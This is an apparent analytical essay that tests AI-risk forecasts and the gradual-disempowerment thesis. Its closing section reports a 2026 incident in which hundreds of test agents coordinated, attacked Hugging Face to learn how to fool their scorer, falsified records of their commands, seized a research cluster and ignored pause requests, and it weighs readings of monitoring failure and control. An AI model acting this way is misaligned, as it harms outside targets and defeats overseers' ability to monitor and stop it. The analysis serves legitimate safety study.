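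The August graders also found some clear misses. In the scenario's account of mid-2026, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and pushes hard to acquire computing power. The graders are not experts on China, but they thought they would probably have heard if this had happened. They had also expected the public to pay more attention to AI, but their chosen survey showed no increase. They suggested that a different measure would have been better, since AI seemed more prominent than a year earlier. That may be true, but specific predictions are useful partly because they prevent forecasters from choosing the test after seeing the result.

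Kokotajlo's method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, check whether events are roughly on track, and move the dates forwards or back. This works if the scenario has the right events in the right order and only the speed is wrong. It helps much less when an event never happens. OpenBrain hurries partly to beat China, so if the Chinese government never tries to compete, changing the dates won't correct the scenario.

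### The November reversal

On 10 November 2026, days after METR reported how much faster Anthropic was making progress, the group compared the scenario with reality again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They calculated from METR's estimates that AI had sped up progress at the company to 1.7 times its historical rate. On that measure, reality was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expected that an AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slowed down.

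A closely related measure, how much AI speeds up AI software research, had been one of the scenario's weakest results in February and August. Someone who had worked on the grading explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of where things stood in early 2025. The measure went from well behind schedule to five months ahead in one autumn, so the speed-up is either changing extremely fast or very hard to measure, or both. The group's own forecasting model had done worse than the scenario. Even with the settings of the group's most bullish member, the model had given a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, and the group couldn't establish why it had been wrong.

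Other people drew weaker conclusions from the same report. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, put the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were expecting superintelligence that year. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of the intelligence explosion who thought METR's redacted report was "missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra, who is among the most alarmed, also wanted far more and better evidence.

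The scenario predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred, but it has still done well compared with most other forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it, and only slightly.

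But nearly all the predictions we can grade so far concern what AI can do, how much it earns and how much computing power it uses. Someone who was sure that people would keep control of AI could have made the same predictions about revenue. dkalish quotes the group's explanation that its forecasts up to 2026 relied heavily on "extrapolating straight lines", and that it was much less certain about what came later. The takeover comes after 2026. Accurate predictions for 2025 and 2026 make a short timetable more credible and show that the authors understand the AI industry, but they are only weak evidence about whether an AI would deceive OpenBrain and kill everyone.

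### Assuming a future instead of predicting it

A researcher can avoid some of these difficulties by not predicting the future. In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, the philosopher Bales (2025) describes two kinds of threat model (a systematic account of how AI could cause a catastrophe). In one kind, the researcher argues that certain claims about the future are plausible. In the other, which Bales calls conditional, the researcher assumes those claims are true and asks how likely a catastrophe would then be.

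His own model is conditional on three assumptions: that no single country, company or person will dominate the world, that change will be slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that no AI will behave like the paperclip maximiser. He then considers the claims that AI will do several kinds of harm, that these harms will make one another much worse, and that together they will be bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe. Kasirzadeh's perfect storm is a scenario of this kind.

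Bales doesn't argue that any of this is inevitable. He compares his work to NASA's studies of how a space mission could fail, in which engineers can consider what would happen if a valve broke without first proving that it will. This is a sensible way to find dangers. But because he concentrates on what could go wrong, he leaves out the possibility that AI will help people defend computers more than it helps others attack them. His model can't show whether AI will make the world more dangerous overall, and he doesn't claim that it can.

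Takeover arguments are often conditional as well. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional sentence, and someone could agree with it while thinking that nobody will build a superintelligence for 200 years.

Readers easily forget that a scenario's risk depends on whether its assumptions hold. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that someone builds a superintelligence in the next few decades, and a 30% chance of a takeover if they do. The chance of a takeover by this route is then 6%, but a reader who remembers only the 30% will think the danger is five times as great. Suppose there is also a 40% chance that the future looks as Bales assumes, and a 5% chance of catastrophe if it does. That adds another 2%. If the two futures can't both happen, the total is 8%, and neither model is an objection to the other. Bales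 gives no numbers, but comparing the two dangers requires estimates of all four probabilities.

Conditional models can also become less useful as the world changes. If METR's findings reflect the start of an intelligence explosion, the assumption that people can keep up may fail within a few years. Bales anticipates this and replies that getting safely through even a short period in which his assumptions hold might be important.

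### Practising for a loss of control

A tabletop exercise puts people in a scenario and makes them decide what to do next. In April and June 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, ran time-pressured exercises about a loss of control at a leading AI company. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) reports that the exercises showed that monitoring and response were well behind what current and near-future models could do.

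An exercise can support only part of that conclusion. The organisers decide what the imaginary AI can do, so participants can learn that they have no plan for an AI that copies itself to another company's computers, but not whether a real AI could do it. Evidence about real models has to come from tests and incidents. In August 2026, IST examined several incidents in which AI agents had broken into real systems or tried to trick people. It found that nobody had been monitoring the agents in real time, which is better evidence of a gap in monitoring than any exercise could provide.

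Exercises are most useful for finding problems that don't depend on the details of the story. In 2019 the American health department ran one called Crimson Contagion, about a new influenza virus spreading from China. It revealed confusion about which agency was in charge and how states would get equipment. The pandemic that began a few months later was caused by a coronavirus, but officials ran into many of the same problems because the government had not had time to fix them or had not tried.

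## How to test claims about slow institutional change

Kokotajlo and colleagues put dates and numbers in *AI 2027* so they could later check how wrong they had been. Nobody can check the gradual-disempowerment argument this way, because it makes no predictions for particular years. It sounds more realistic than a story about superintelligence, mainly because it concerns familiar things such as jobs, taxes and elections, but claims about familiar things can also be hard to test. Almost anything banks do next year, for example, will be compatible with the claim that people will slowly lose control of lending.

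### Why the argument is hard to test

Suppose labour's share of national income falls from 60% to 52%. Someone who accepts the gradual disempowerment argument can call this an early stage of disempowerment, and a sceptic can reply that 52% is still a lot. Neither is clearly wrong, because nobody has established how much influence people can lose before they are unable to get it back. Until someone proposes a threshold, a defender can also respond to any good news by saying that the loss hasn't happened yet. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) lists this threshold among the questions that still need research.

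Ordinary economic change can also look like the start of disempowerment. In 1900 about four in ten American workers worked on farms, and by 2000 only about one in fifty did. A measure of the economy's need for farmers would have collapsed, but the farmers' children found other jobs and kept their votes. Rising wages may not show that a change is ordinary. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise while machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything.

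The clearest confirmation would be a serious but failed attempt to take back control, which would come too late to be useful. Doctors have a similar problem with strokes, so they measure blood pressure, which they know predicts strokes because they have followed many thousands of patients. But there is only one world economy, and nobody has watched one slip out of human control. Takeover arguments have the same problem with their final step, although developers can at least test individual models for deception.

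Smaller institutions offer a partial solution, because there are many of them and they can run experiments. The bank with the obedient lender could switch the system off for one week every year and have its staff make the loans. If the staff manage it each time, the bank can still correct the system, however many loans it makes in the other 51 weeks. If they manage in the first year but can't make the loans at all in the sixth, the bank learns of the problem while some of its former loan officers can still train the staff.

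### Indicators for the economy, culture and politics

Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure human influence in each of these three systems. Their central claim is that if institutions need people less, people will lose influence over them. Because this claim is conditional, slow adoption of AI doesn't count against it, though it does suggest that people have more time. The best evidence against the claim would be an institution that hardly needed people's work any more and still did what they wanted.

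| System | Proposed indicators | What researchers can measure now | What would count against the thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour's share of income, AI's share of income, and the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes | Labour's share, with disputes about method | AI does most of the work in an industry, but workers and customers can still change what it does |
| Culture | The share of popular content that people create, and how common and deep relationships with AI are | Estimates from software that detects AI text, and surveys about AI companions | AI makes most content, but people's tastes and campaigns still decide what spreads |
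| Politics | The complexity of laws, the role of AI in courts, policy and security, and how well democratic procedures work | The length of laws, and comparisons of policy with opinion polls | Agencies that rely heavily on AI still change course after an election |

Of the economic indicators, which look the most precise, only labour's share of income has a long record. Kulveit and colleagues want national accounts to treat AI as a separate category from labour and capital. At present, if a bank replaces its loan officers with a rented AI system, the rent ends up as other companies' wages and profits, and the AI's contribution isn't recorded separately. Counting the decisions that AI makes is harder still, because if a manager approves every AI recommendation without reading it, the decisions are still recorded as the manager's.

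Authorship is also hard to assign in culture. If a reporter drafts a story, a model rewrites it and an editor cuts it in half, it is unclear whether a person or a machine wrote it. A high share of AI content wouldn't prove much anyway, since people might like it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that a culture with a lot of AI content would not be obviously bad in itself. They worry that people would be less able to steer it, so the relevant evidence would be a case where many people wanted a cultural change and failed to get it. They also suggest testing how well models write persuasive prose or invent ideologies, but this would only measure AI's capacity to change a culture.

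Researchers need to know how much political influence people had before AI. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared public opinion with government policy on 1,779 questions between 1981 and 2002, and concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Critics replied that average and rich Americans agreed on most of the questions, so average citizens often got what they wanted. If the paper was right, the same finding in 2035 could not be attributed to AI. Long laws are even weaker evidence of AI's effect, because tax codes were already incomprehensible before AI.

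### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau runs the largest regular survey of American firms' use of AI. It divides a sample of about 1.2 million businesses into six groups and asks each business to respond every 12 weeks (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 2026). The share of firms that said they had used AI in the previous two weeks rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Census figures reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. If adoption continued at that pace, half of American firms would use AI by late 2029.

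*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) documents two changes to the bureau's question. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether firms used AI in "producing goods or services", and about 12% of those with at least 250 employees said yes that September. It then asked about "any of its business functions", and by February 2026 about 30% of large firms said yes. Much of that increase probably came from the new question. An executive order led to the second change, and since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", with a note that it was formerly called AI. The national figure barely moved, to 24.2% and then 25.0%. Only about one business in ten answered during the bureau's detailed AI survey the previous winter, and the others may use AI more or less than those that did.

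Other surveys produce very different numbers:

- **By number of employees:** *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of firms used AI last winter, but that the figure was 32% if each firm counted in proportion to its workforce.
- **By individual:** Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of people surveyed in November 2025 used generative AI for work.
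- **By executive:** Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms used it.

These results don't necessarily conflict. If one firm with 910 employees uses AI and nine firms with ten employees each do not, 10% of firms use it but 91% of workers are at a firm that does.

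None of these figures measures influence. A florist who asks a chatbot for a slogan and a bank that lets AI decide every loan would each count as one firm. How firms use AI is more informative, and so far most use it modestly. Two-thirds of the firms that use it told the Census Bureau that it only helped people with tasks, without replacing tasks or creating new ones. Only 2% of firms reported that AI had reduced their workforce. In the executives' survey, nine in ten saw no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years, though on average they expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three.

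These results are strong evidence against the claim that AI has already pushed people out of most firms. They fit well with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that diffusion takes decades, but also with the early part of gradual disempowerment.

Forecasts of adoption are at least easy to check. TechInformed reports on a government working paper that compared firms' expectations with what they did six months later. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were. Their forecasts were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter and it grew by 14%. Someone who predicts disempowerment could make the same kind of forecast, for example that by 2030 most large banks will be unable to keep making loans if they lose access to AI for a week.

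### Young workers in exposed jobs

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses payroll records from ADP to look for AI's early effects on employment. It follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranks occupations by how much of the work AI could affect.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the rest. If the exposed occupations had kept pace, they would now employ about 110 young workers for every 100 they employed in 2022. They employ about 89, which is 19% fewer. The study's headline figure of 19% is this gap, not the share of jobs that disappeared. The gap was 15% in July 2025.

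Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6%. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to AI, and was flat or rising where they use it to help with their own work.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. Some of the gap opened before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they allow for how much education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys. Their sample also has a higher share of large firms and of people in exposed occupations than the country as a whole. The gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which counts against the explanation that high rates discouraged hiring. It also remains when they leave out technology firms.

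A policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford, says other researchers have found similar effects on hiring in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. That date slightly weakens the AI explanation, because ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and few firms could have changed their hiring before the year ended.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the gap would be direct evidence about jobs, not about influence. It fits both the story of the obedient lender, whose bank stopped replacing its loan officers, and an ordinary change in which young people train for something else. The next few years could help distinguish the two. If the change is ordinary, young people should move into other occupations and the gap should stop growing. If it is the start of something larger, the effect should spread to older workers and to jobs that now look safe.

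### Labour's share of income

Kulveit and colleagues say that labour's share of American income stayed at around 60% for more than a century. A fall in that share would not be a reliable warning about AI, because it has already fallen without much help from AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure for businesses fell from roughly 63% in 2000 to roughly 57% by the mid-2010s, when language models could do very little. Economists have blamed offshoring, cheaper machinery and the growth of a few dominant companies. Some of the fall may also come from how the share is measured, because statisticians have to estimate how much of a self-employed plumber's income is pay for his work and how much is a return on his van and tools.

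Another six-point fall in labour's share over fifteen years would therefore look like a continuation of the earlier trend. A six-point fall in three years, mostly in the industries that use AI most, would be much harder to account for with the existing explanations. If AI did half of all office work and labour's share stayed where it was, the economic part of the thesis would be in doubt. Its defenders could still point to the model in which wages collapse late, but they would need to say how late they expect the collapse to come.

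A falling labour share would also exaggerate workers' loss of income if they owned much of the capital, as in one version of the tax example.

### States that live on oil

Some states, which political scientists call rentier states, already get most of their money from something other than their citizens' work. Kulveit and colleagues use them as a partial precedent for a state funded by AI. A government that sells oil can tax its citizens lightly, so they have less reason to demand a say in how it spends their taxes. It can also use the oil money to keep the army and other powerful groups loyal.

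Statistical studies disagree about whether dependence on oil makes countries less democratic. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo 2011) objected that these countries might have been undemocratic even without oil. It used much longer records to compare each country with its own past, and found no sign that greater reliance on oil and minerals made countries more authoritarian.

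The choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose five monarchies discover oil in 1930 and are still monarchies in 1990, while many of their neighbours have become democracies. Comparing countries in 1990 makes oil look bad for democracy. Comparing each monarchy with its own past shows no change, although oil may be why. Haber and Menaldo tried to allow for this by estimating how the countries would have developed without oil. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil began to obstruct democracy only after the 1970s, when many governments took control of it from foreign companies, which had until then received much of the money.

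Norway is a counterexample. It began producing oil in 1971 and is still one of the world's most democratic countries. It puts its oil revenue into a public fund and spends only a small part of the fund each year. Norwegians had an elected parliament and votes for all adults long before the oil, so they could decide what to do with the money. This suggests that people can keep their influence over a state that becomes rich without them if they already have strong institutions. Norway is only a partial test, though, because it still taxes its citizens heavily and needs them to work.

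The Gulf monarchies are closer to a state that doesn't need its citizens' labour. In Qatar, foreigners do the great majority of the work and have few political rights, which is another sign that needing people's work doesn't guarantee treating them well. Citizens receive generous benefits but have little say in government, which is closer to relative disempowerment.

Evidence from the oil states may understate the danger, because those states still rely on human soldiers and police, and a state with automated forces would not. It may also overstate the danger, because most of them had weak democratic institutions, or none, when the oil money arrived.

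### What 272 experts thought

Where measurements are missing, researchers sometimes ask experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The 272 experts recruited came from 37 countries. About four-fifths completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

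The experts considered 24 risks over the next five years, but gave probabilities only for those they said they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the global collapse of democracy. They did this twice, first assuming that nobody would take new measures against AI risks, and then assuming that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective ones.

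| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI that pursues its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The first three are risks from what AI can do, and the other two are mainly social. The experts gave inequality and unemployment, another social risk, an 11% chance of causing a catastrophe even with practical measures in place, so they didn't regard either kind as negligible. The differences between the two kinds are also small. The 95% confidence interval is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for concentration of power.

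Those intervals describe uncertainty about the experts' average opinion, although they make the numbers look like measurements. If everyone on the panel had answered 20%, the interval would have had no width, even if they were all wrong. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise belief and are not calibrated frequencies. Some of the experts volunteered for the survey, and those who did may worry about AI risks more than most. The experts also assessed the risks they specialise in, and earlier research suggests that specialists give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Because they saw one another's answers, any later agreement among them is not independent confirmation.

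The categories also fit the two arguments badly. "Dangerous capabilities" includes criminals who misuse AI as well as systems that disobey, and none of the probabilities is for human extinction. Another storm as costly as Hurricane Katrina would pass the financial threshold for a catastrophe, by Carlsmith's estimate of Katrina's cost. The closest category to gradual disempowerment, loss of human agency, was not among the five the experts considered most severe. That may reflect the method, because Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their scale makes a security disaster easier to picture than a gradual social change.

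We can check some of these opinions in September 2030. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by then if nobody took new measures, and the other six more than a 5% chance. If those figures are right, about two of the 24 should have caused one by that date. If none has, the panel was probably too pessimistic, unless new measures worked or the risks are so closely linked that usually either all of them cause a catastrophe or none does. The result would be much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, since even the bank with the obedient lender took fifteen years to lose its skill.

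## The agent incidents of 2026 and how each side reads them

Nobody can grade the panel until 2030, but a smaller test of the takeover argument came in July 2026. Over a few days, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person had told them to, and OpenAI took a week to find out. The unprompted attack resembles the scheming lender, and OpenAI's failure to notice it sooner resembles the bank where nobody could judge a loan any more, so people with very different views of AI risk have claimed the incident as evidence.

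### What happened in July

OpenAI had given the agents a test called ExploitGym. In each task, the agent must exploit a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, which proves that it broke in. To see what its models could do, OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards in its public products. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Most of the activity came from an experimental model that, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the company never intended to release.

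METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, describes what the agents did. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task left a message where other agents could read it. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates in this table.

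| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left notes for one another during training and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this in late May |
| 4–5 July | Caused an outage through heavy activity | Security staff made repairs, which happened to wipe the agents' message board |
| 8 July | Started a new board | OpenAI had resumed its tests |
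| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 13–19 July | Gained full control of a research cluster at OpenAI | Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it |
| 19–21 July | Lost access as OpenAI stopped the tests | OpenAI received an alert, traced the attack to its own agents and said so publicly |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned only days later that it was responsible for the attack.

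The agents write out their reasoning before they act, and METR could read that reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would check whether an agent had obtained its flag in the intended way. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so even a successful attack would not have raised their scores.

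This account differs from the first reports. In July, Fortune (2026) described agents searching for the answers to their test, and many people still describe the incident that way. The difference matters because an agent searching only for the answers could have stopped on the first evening.

The agents also organised themselves. One of them gave out about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed work on to others. Some agents ran experiments because the results would help the group, even though doing so was likely to ruin their own chances on the test. But agents also sometimes ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way.

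When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them joined it. METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task and unethical, but expected it to help the group. One agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. A few refused altogether, and one called the others' actions "clearly unethical".

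OpenAI says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". But people chose the tasks, and Forlini points out that OpenAI's report leaves out the exact instructions. An instruction to succeed by any means would make the attack less surprising, although it would hardly be an order to attack Hugging Face.

### How far the agents got

The incident shows that real AI systems can coordinate for days on work their developer has forbidden, and can do damage outside the developer's computers. Before July, people who made this claim had to rely mainly on small demonstrations and stories.

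The incident doesn't establish that such systems can keep going once people try to stop them. The agents ran on OpenAI's computers and used up budgets OpenAI had given them. Early on 12 July, many of them stopped at the same time, including every central coordinator of the attack that METR had identified, and activity against Hugging Face fell sharply. METR doesn't know why they stopped. OpenAI later stopped the remaining tests and locked away the main model. In its account, OpenAI doesn't mention any agent that copied itself elsewhere to keep running.

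The agents' control of OpenAI's research cluster is more worrying, because a takeover that began inside an AI company would probably need similar control. Almost all the independent evidence ends on 13 July, before the agents gained that control. OpenAI set the dates that METR could examine.

The evidence that the agents hid what they were doing is mixed. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made the record show a different command from the one it had run. METR found only small, obvious tests of this technique but could not rule out subtler uses. Where agents explained why they wanted to alter records, they were always trying to deceive the scorer, not people, so the incident provides little evidence of how well they would have deceived people if they had tried.

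The incident also provides almost no evidence for the last premise of the takeover argument, that misaligned systems could defeat everyone who opposed them. The agents obtained some private data from one company, which cut them off within three days. The agents had no weapons, and the incident didn't test whether they could persuade a government to leave them alone.

### Other incidents

Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that systems from several developers have attacked outside organisations without instructions. An Anthropic model hacked another company, apparently because it mistook a real environment for a simulation. Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government created to guard against such threats, accidentally launched an attack while testing a leading model. Common Dreams' *The Gordian Knot of AI Alignment* adds Google to the companies that have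 reported hacking by their agents and says some of the targets were government institutions.

These cases may have different causes. A model that thinks it is in a simulation is mistaken about its environment, but most of OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was real. An agent can also do serious harm without pursuing a forbidden aim. The Indian Express' *AI’s real danger is not the future* describes a heritage project in Bengaluru that lost about 15% of its records, including photographs of temples and inscriptions, when a coding agent tried to clear temporary files and got a quotation mark wrong.

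### A warning about alignment

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, reads the incident as a warning shot, an early failure that does limited damage but reveals a much larger danger. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives her personal view that the incident was far worse than she had expected. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but she found a large group working together. Six months earlier, a typical case of cheating involved one agent editing its own test. Compared with those earlier cases, she writes, this one feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover.

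Her reading best explains why the agents continued even though they knew they were breaking the rules. It also fits their pursuit of passwords and access that had no immediate use for their own tasks. OpenAI says some of them were collecting whatever might be useful to the group, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense only doing what OpenAI had asked, since it was trying to pass the test, but rejects the conclusion that this wasn't a misaligned AI going rogue. The scheming lender was also trying to do something close to what its developers had trained it to do.

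After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model would attack the surrounding computer systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. This finding fits less well with the view that the agents had a strong and settled aim of their own, because a change of instructions should not then have made so much difference. Still, a small rate can matter when there are many agents, since a single message was enough to start the board in July. If half of 20,000 agents attacked under the test conditions, up to 100 might still do so with the usual instructions.

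"More than half of the way" is also hard to assess, because there is no agreed scale for measuring progress toward a takeover. Going from one cheating agent to 700 is a large change, but a takeover would still require control of armies and governments, and more cheating doesn't necessarily bring a system closer to that.

Cotra expects that within six months, by around the end of February 2027, leading agents will be capable of running secretly inside an AI company and staying there. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the company's monitoring. As the company handed over more of its work, they could come to control the development of later models, and by then governments and armies might depend on those models too.

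One way to test her claim would be to ask a model to attempt a secret operation on an isolated copy of a company's systems, with people watching. This would be better than waiting for an incident, because nobody would see a successful secret operation. If leading models still failed this test badly in March 2027, her timetable would look wrong.

Her route to a takeover depends on institutions at nearly every step after the first. Someone has to give the agents more of the company's work, and governments have to rely on models they can't check. One of her readers listed more direct routes, such as robots, pathogens and nuclear weapons, but thought most of them would not be available within six months. Her account therefore combines the two arguments, much as Christiano's did in 2019. According to Wiblin, Christiano now thinks a swarm of AI models could try to overthrow a government as early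 as 2027, and might succeed.

### Bad boundaries and bad rewards

A less alarming reading is that OpenAI built a bad test and trained its models to behave badly in it. OpenAI's own investigation supplies much of the evidence. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some of that gap is unsurprising, since an agent that finishes its task has less reason to ask for help. But the gap does suggest that the trouble began where the agents had no legitimate way to succeed and had not learned to give up.

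Training had made this worse. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools, and the training process rewarded some of this behavior. OpenAI also thinks the forbidden messages began because it had trained models to work together on other tasks. The journalist Fareed Zakaria, whom Common Dreams quotes, makes the more general point that in July the agents were persistent, resourceful and collaborative, as OpenAI had wanted them to be.

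This explains where the behaviour came from better than the alignment reading does, but it is compatible with that reading. Wiener's bottle factory overproduces because its owner specified the wrong goal, and bad rewards are one of the main reasons given in takeover arguments for expecting misaligned AI. Someone who accepts all of OpenAI's findings about training can still agree with Cotra, and would disagree with her only if they thought the faults were easy to find and correct.

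It also leaves some of the behaviour unexplained. One of Cotra's readers suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to finish their tasks, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do so. That explains most of what happened, but not why some agents ruined their own chances in order to help others. They may have learned in training that helping other agents is usually rewarded, and kept doing it where it wasn't. If so, the reward still caused the behaviour, but a developer who looked only at this test would not have found the problem.

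If bad boundaries and rewards were the main cause, correcting them should make such incidents rarer even as models become more capable. OpenAI is now training models to report the problem or stop when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. If its models stop attacking systems in ExploitGym but do something equally serious in a different kind of test, the problem was probably broader than ExploitGym. The September reports can't settle this, because they included attacks from before July that had only just become public.

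### Competition and weak oversight

OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs but not on the tests that led to the attack. A team saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage in July didn't know how much this mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

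People who read the incidents structurally ask why a company with so much expertise left these gaps. One suggested answer is that AI companies are racing each other and almost nobody outside can make them slow down. The AI research blog Interconnects doesn't expect the leading companies to slow down meaningfully, or the government to become capable enough to manage the risk. It calls the industry "wildly, collectively unprepared" for the next year or two. Helen Toner of Georgetown University (*The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time*, 2026) called the incident evidence of a huge blind spot in AI policy.

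The evidence of weak oversight is strong. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which left out how training had produced the behaviour and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. They admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected how they wrote the report, though they stand by its conclusions. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report wanted OpenAI to allow the kind of access that American investigators have after a plane crash. Another incident, in which agents used an old wiki to communicate, became public only in September. According to *AI #185*, a newsletter also posted on LessWrong, OpenAI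 had decided not to disclose it.

The evidence that competition caused the gaps is much weaker. OpenAI does not say that anyone skipped the monitoring to beat a rival, although a company would be unlikely to volunteer this. Large organisations often fail to pass warnings to the right people, even when they have no competitors. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell, also launched an attack by accident. OpenAI paused some of its training afterwards, at what it describes as significant cost. This suggests that a company can slow down after a public embarrassment, but not that it would do so without one.

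Competition and weak oversight can't explain why the agents attacked anyone. A careless bank with an honest loan officer loses money through mistakes, but the loan officer doesn't break into another bank. But an unreliable model might have done no harm at a company that was monitoring it. The test that Zwetsloot and Dafoe propose for structural causes gives a mixed answer here, because a more careful engineer could have switched on the monitoring and probably prevented this attack, but might not have prevented the next one at another company.

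If this reading is right, precautions will weaken once public attention moves on, particularly if a rival takes the lead. OpenAI says that for the most serious alerts, staff must now pause the activity within 30 minutes unless they can show the alert is false. An outside inspector could check in a year whether staff still follow this rule. If they follow it even during a close race with a competitor, the case for blaming competition will be weaker.

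### Kapoor and Narayanan's middle position

The incident challenged the view that AI is a normal technology which people can control without drastic measures. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published on 14 September 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan try to reconcile two groups' reactions to it. Many AI safety researchers saw an alignment crisis and expected worse to follow as agents learned to hide their reasoning, while many cybersecurity specialists saw a company that had neglected basic precautions.

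Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the security specialists that this was mainly a security problem. They say known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and companies should be legally liable for what their agents do. But they don't think 30-year-old security methods are enough, because agents will become harder to control as they become more capable. They want more research on control, better tools based on what researchers already know, and changes inside companies so that staff use those tools. They expect additional money to achieve more if spent on control than on alignment.

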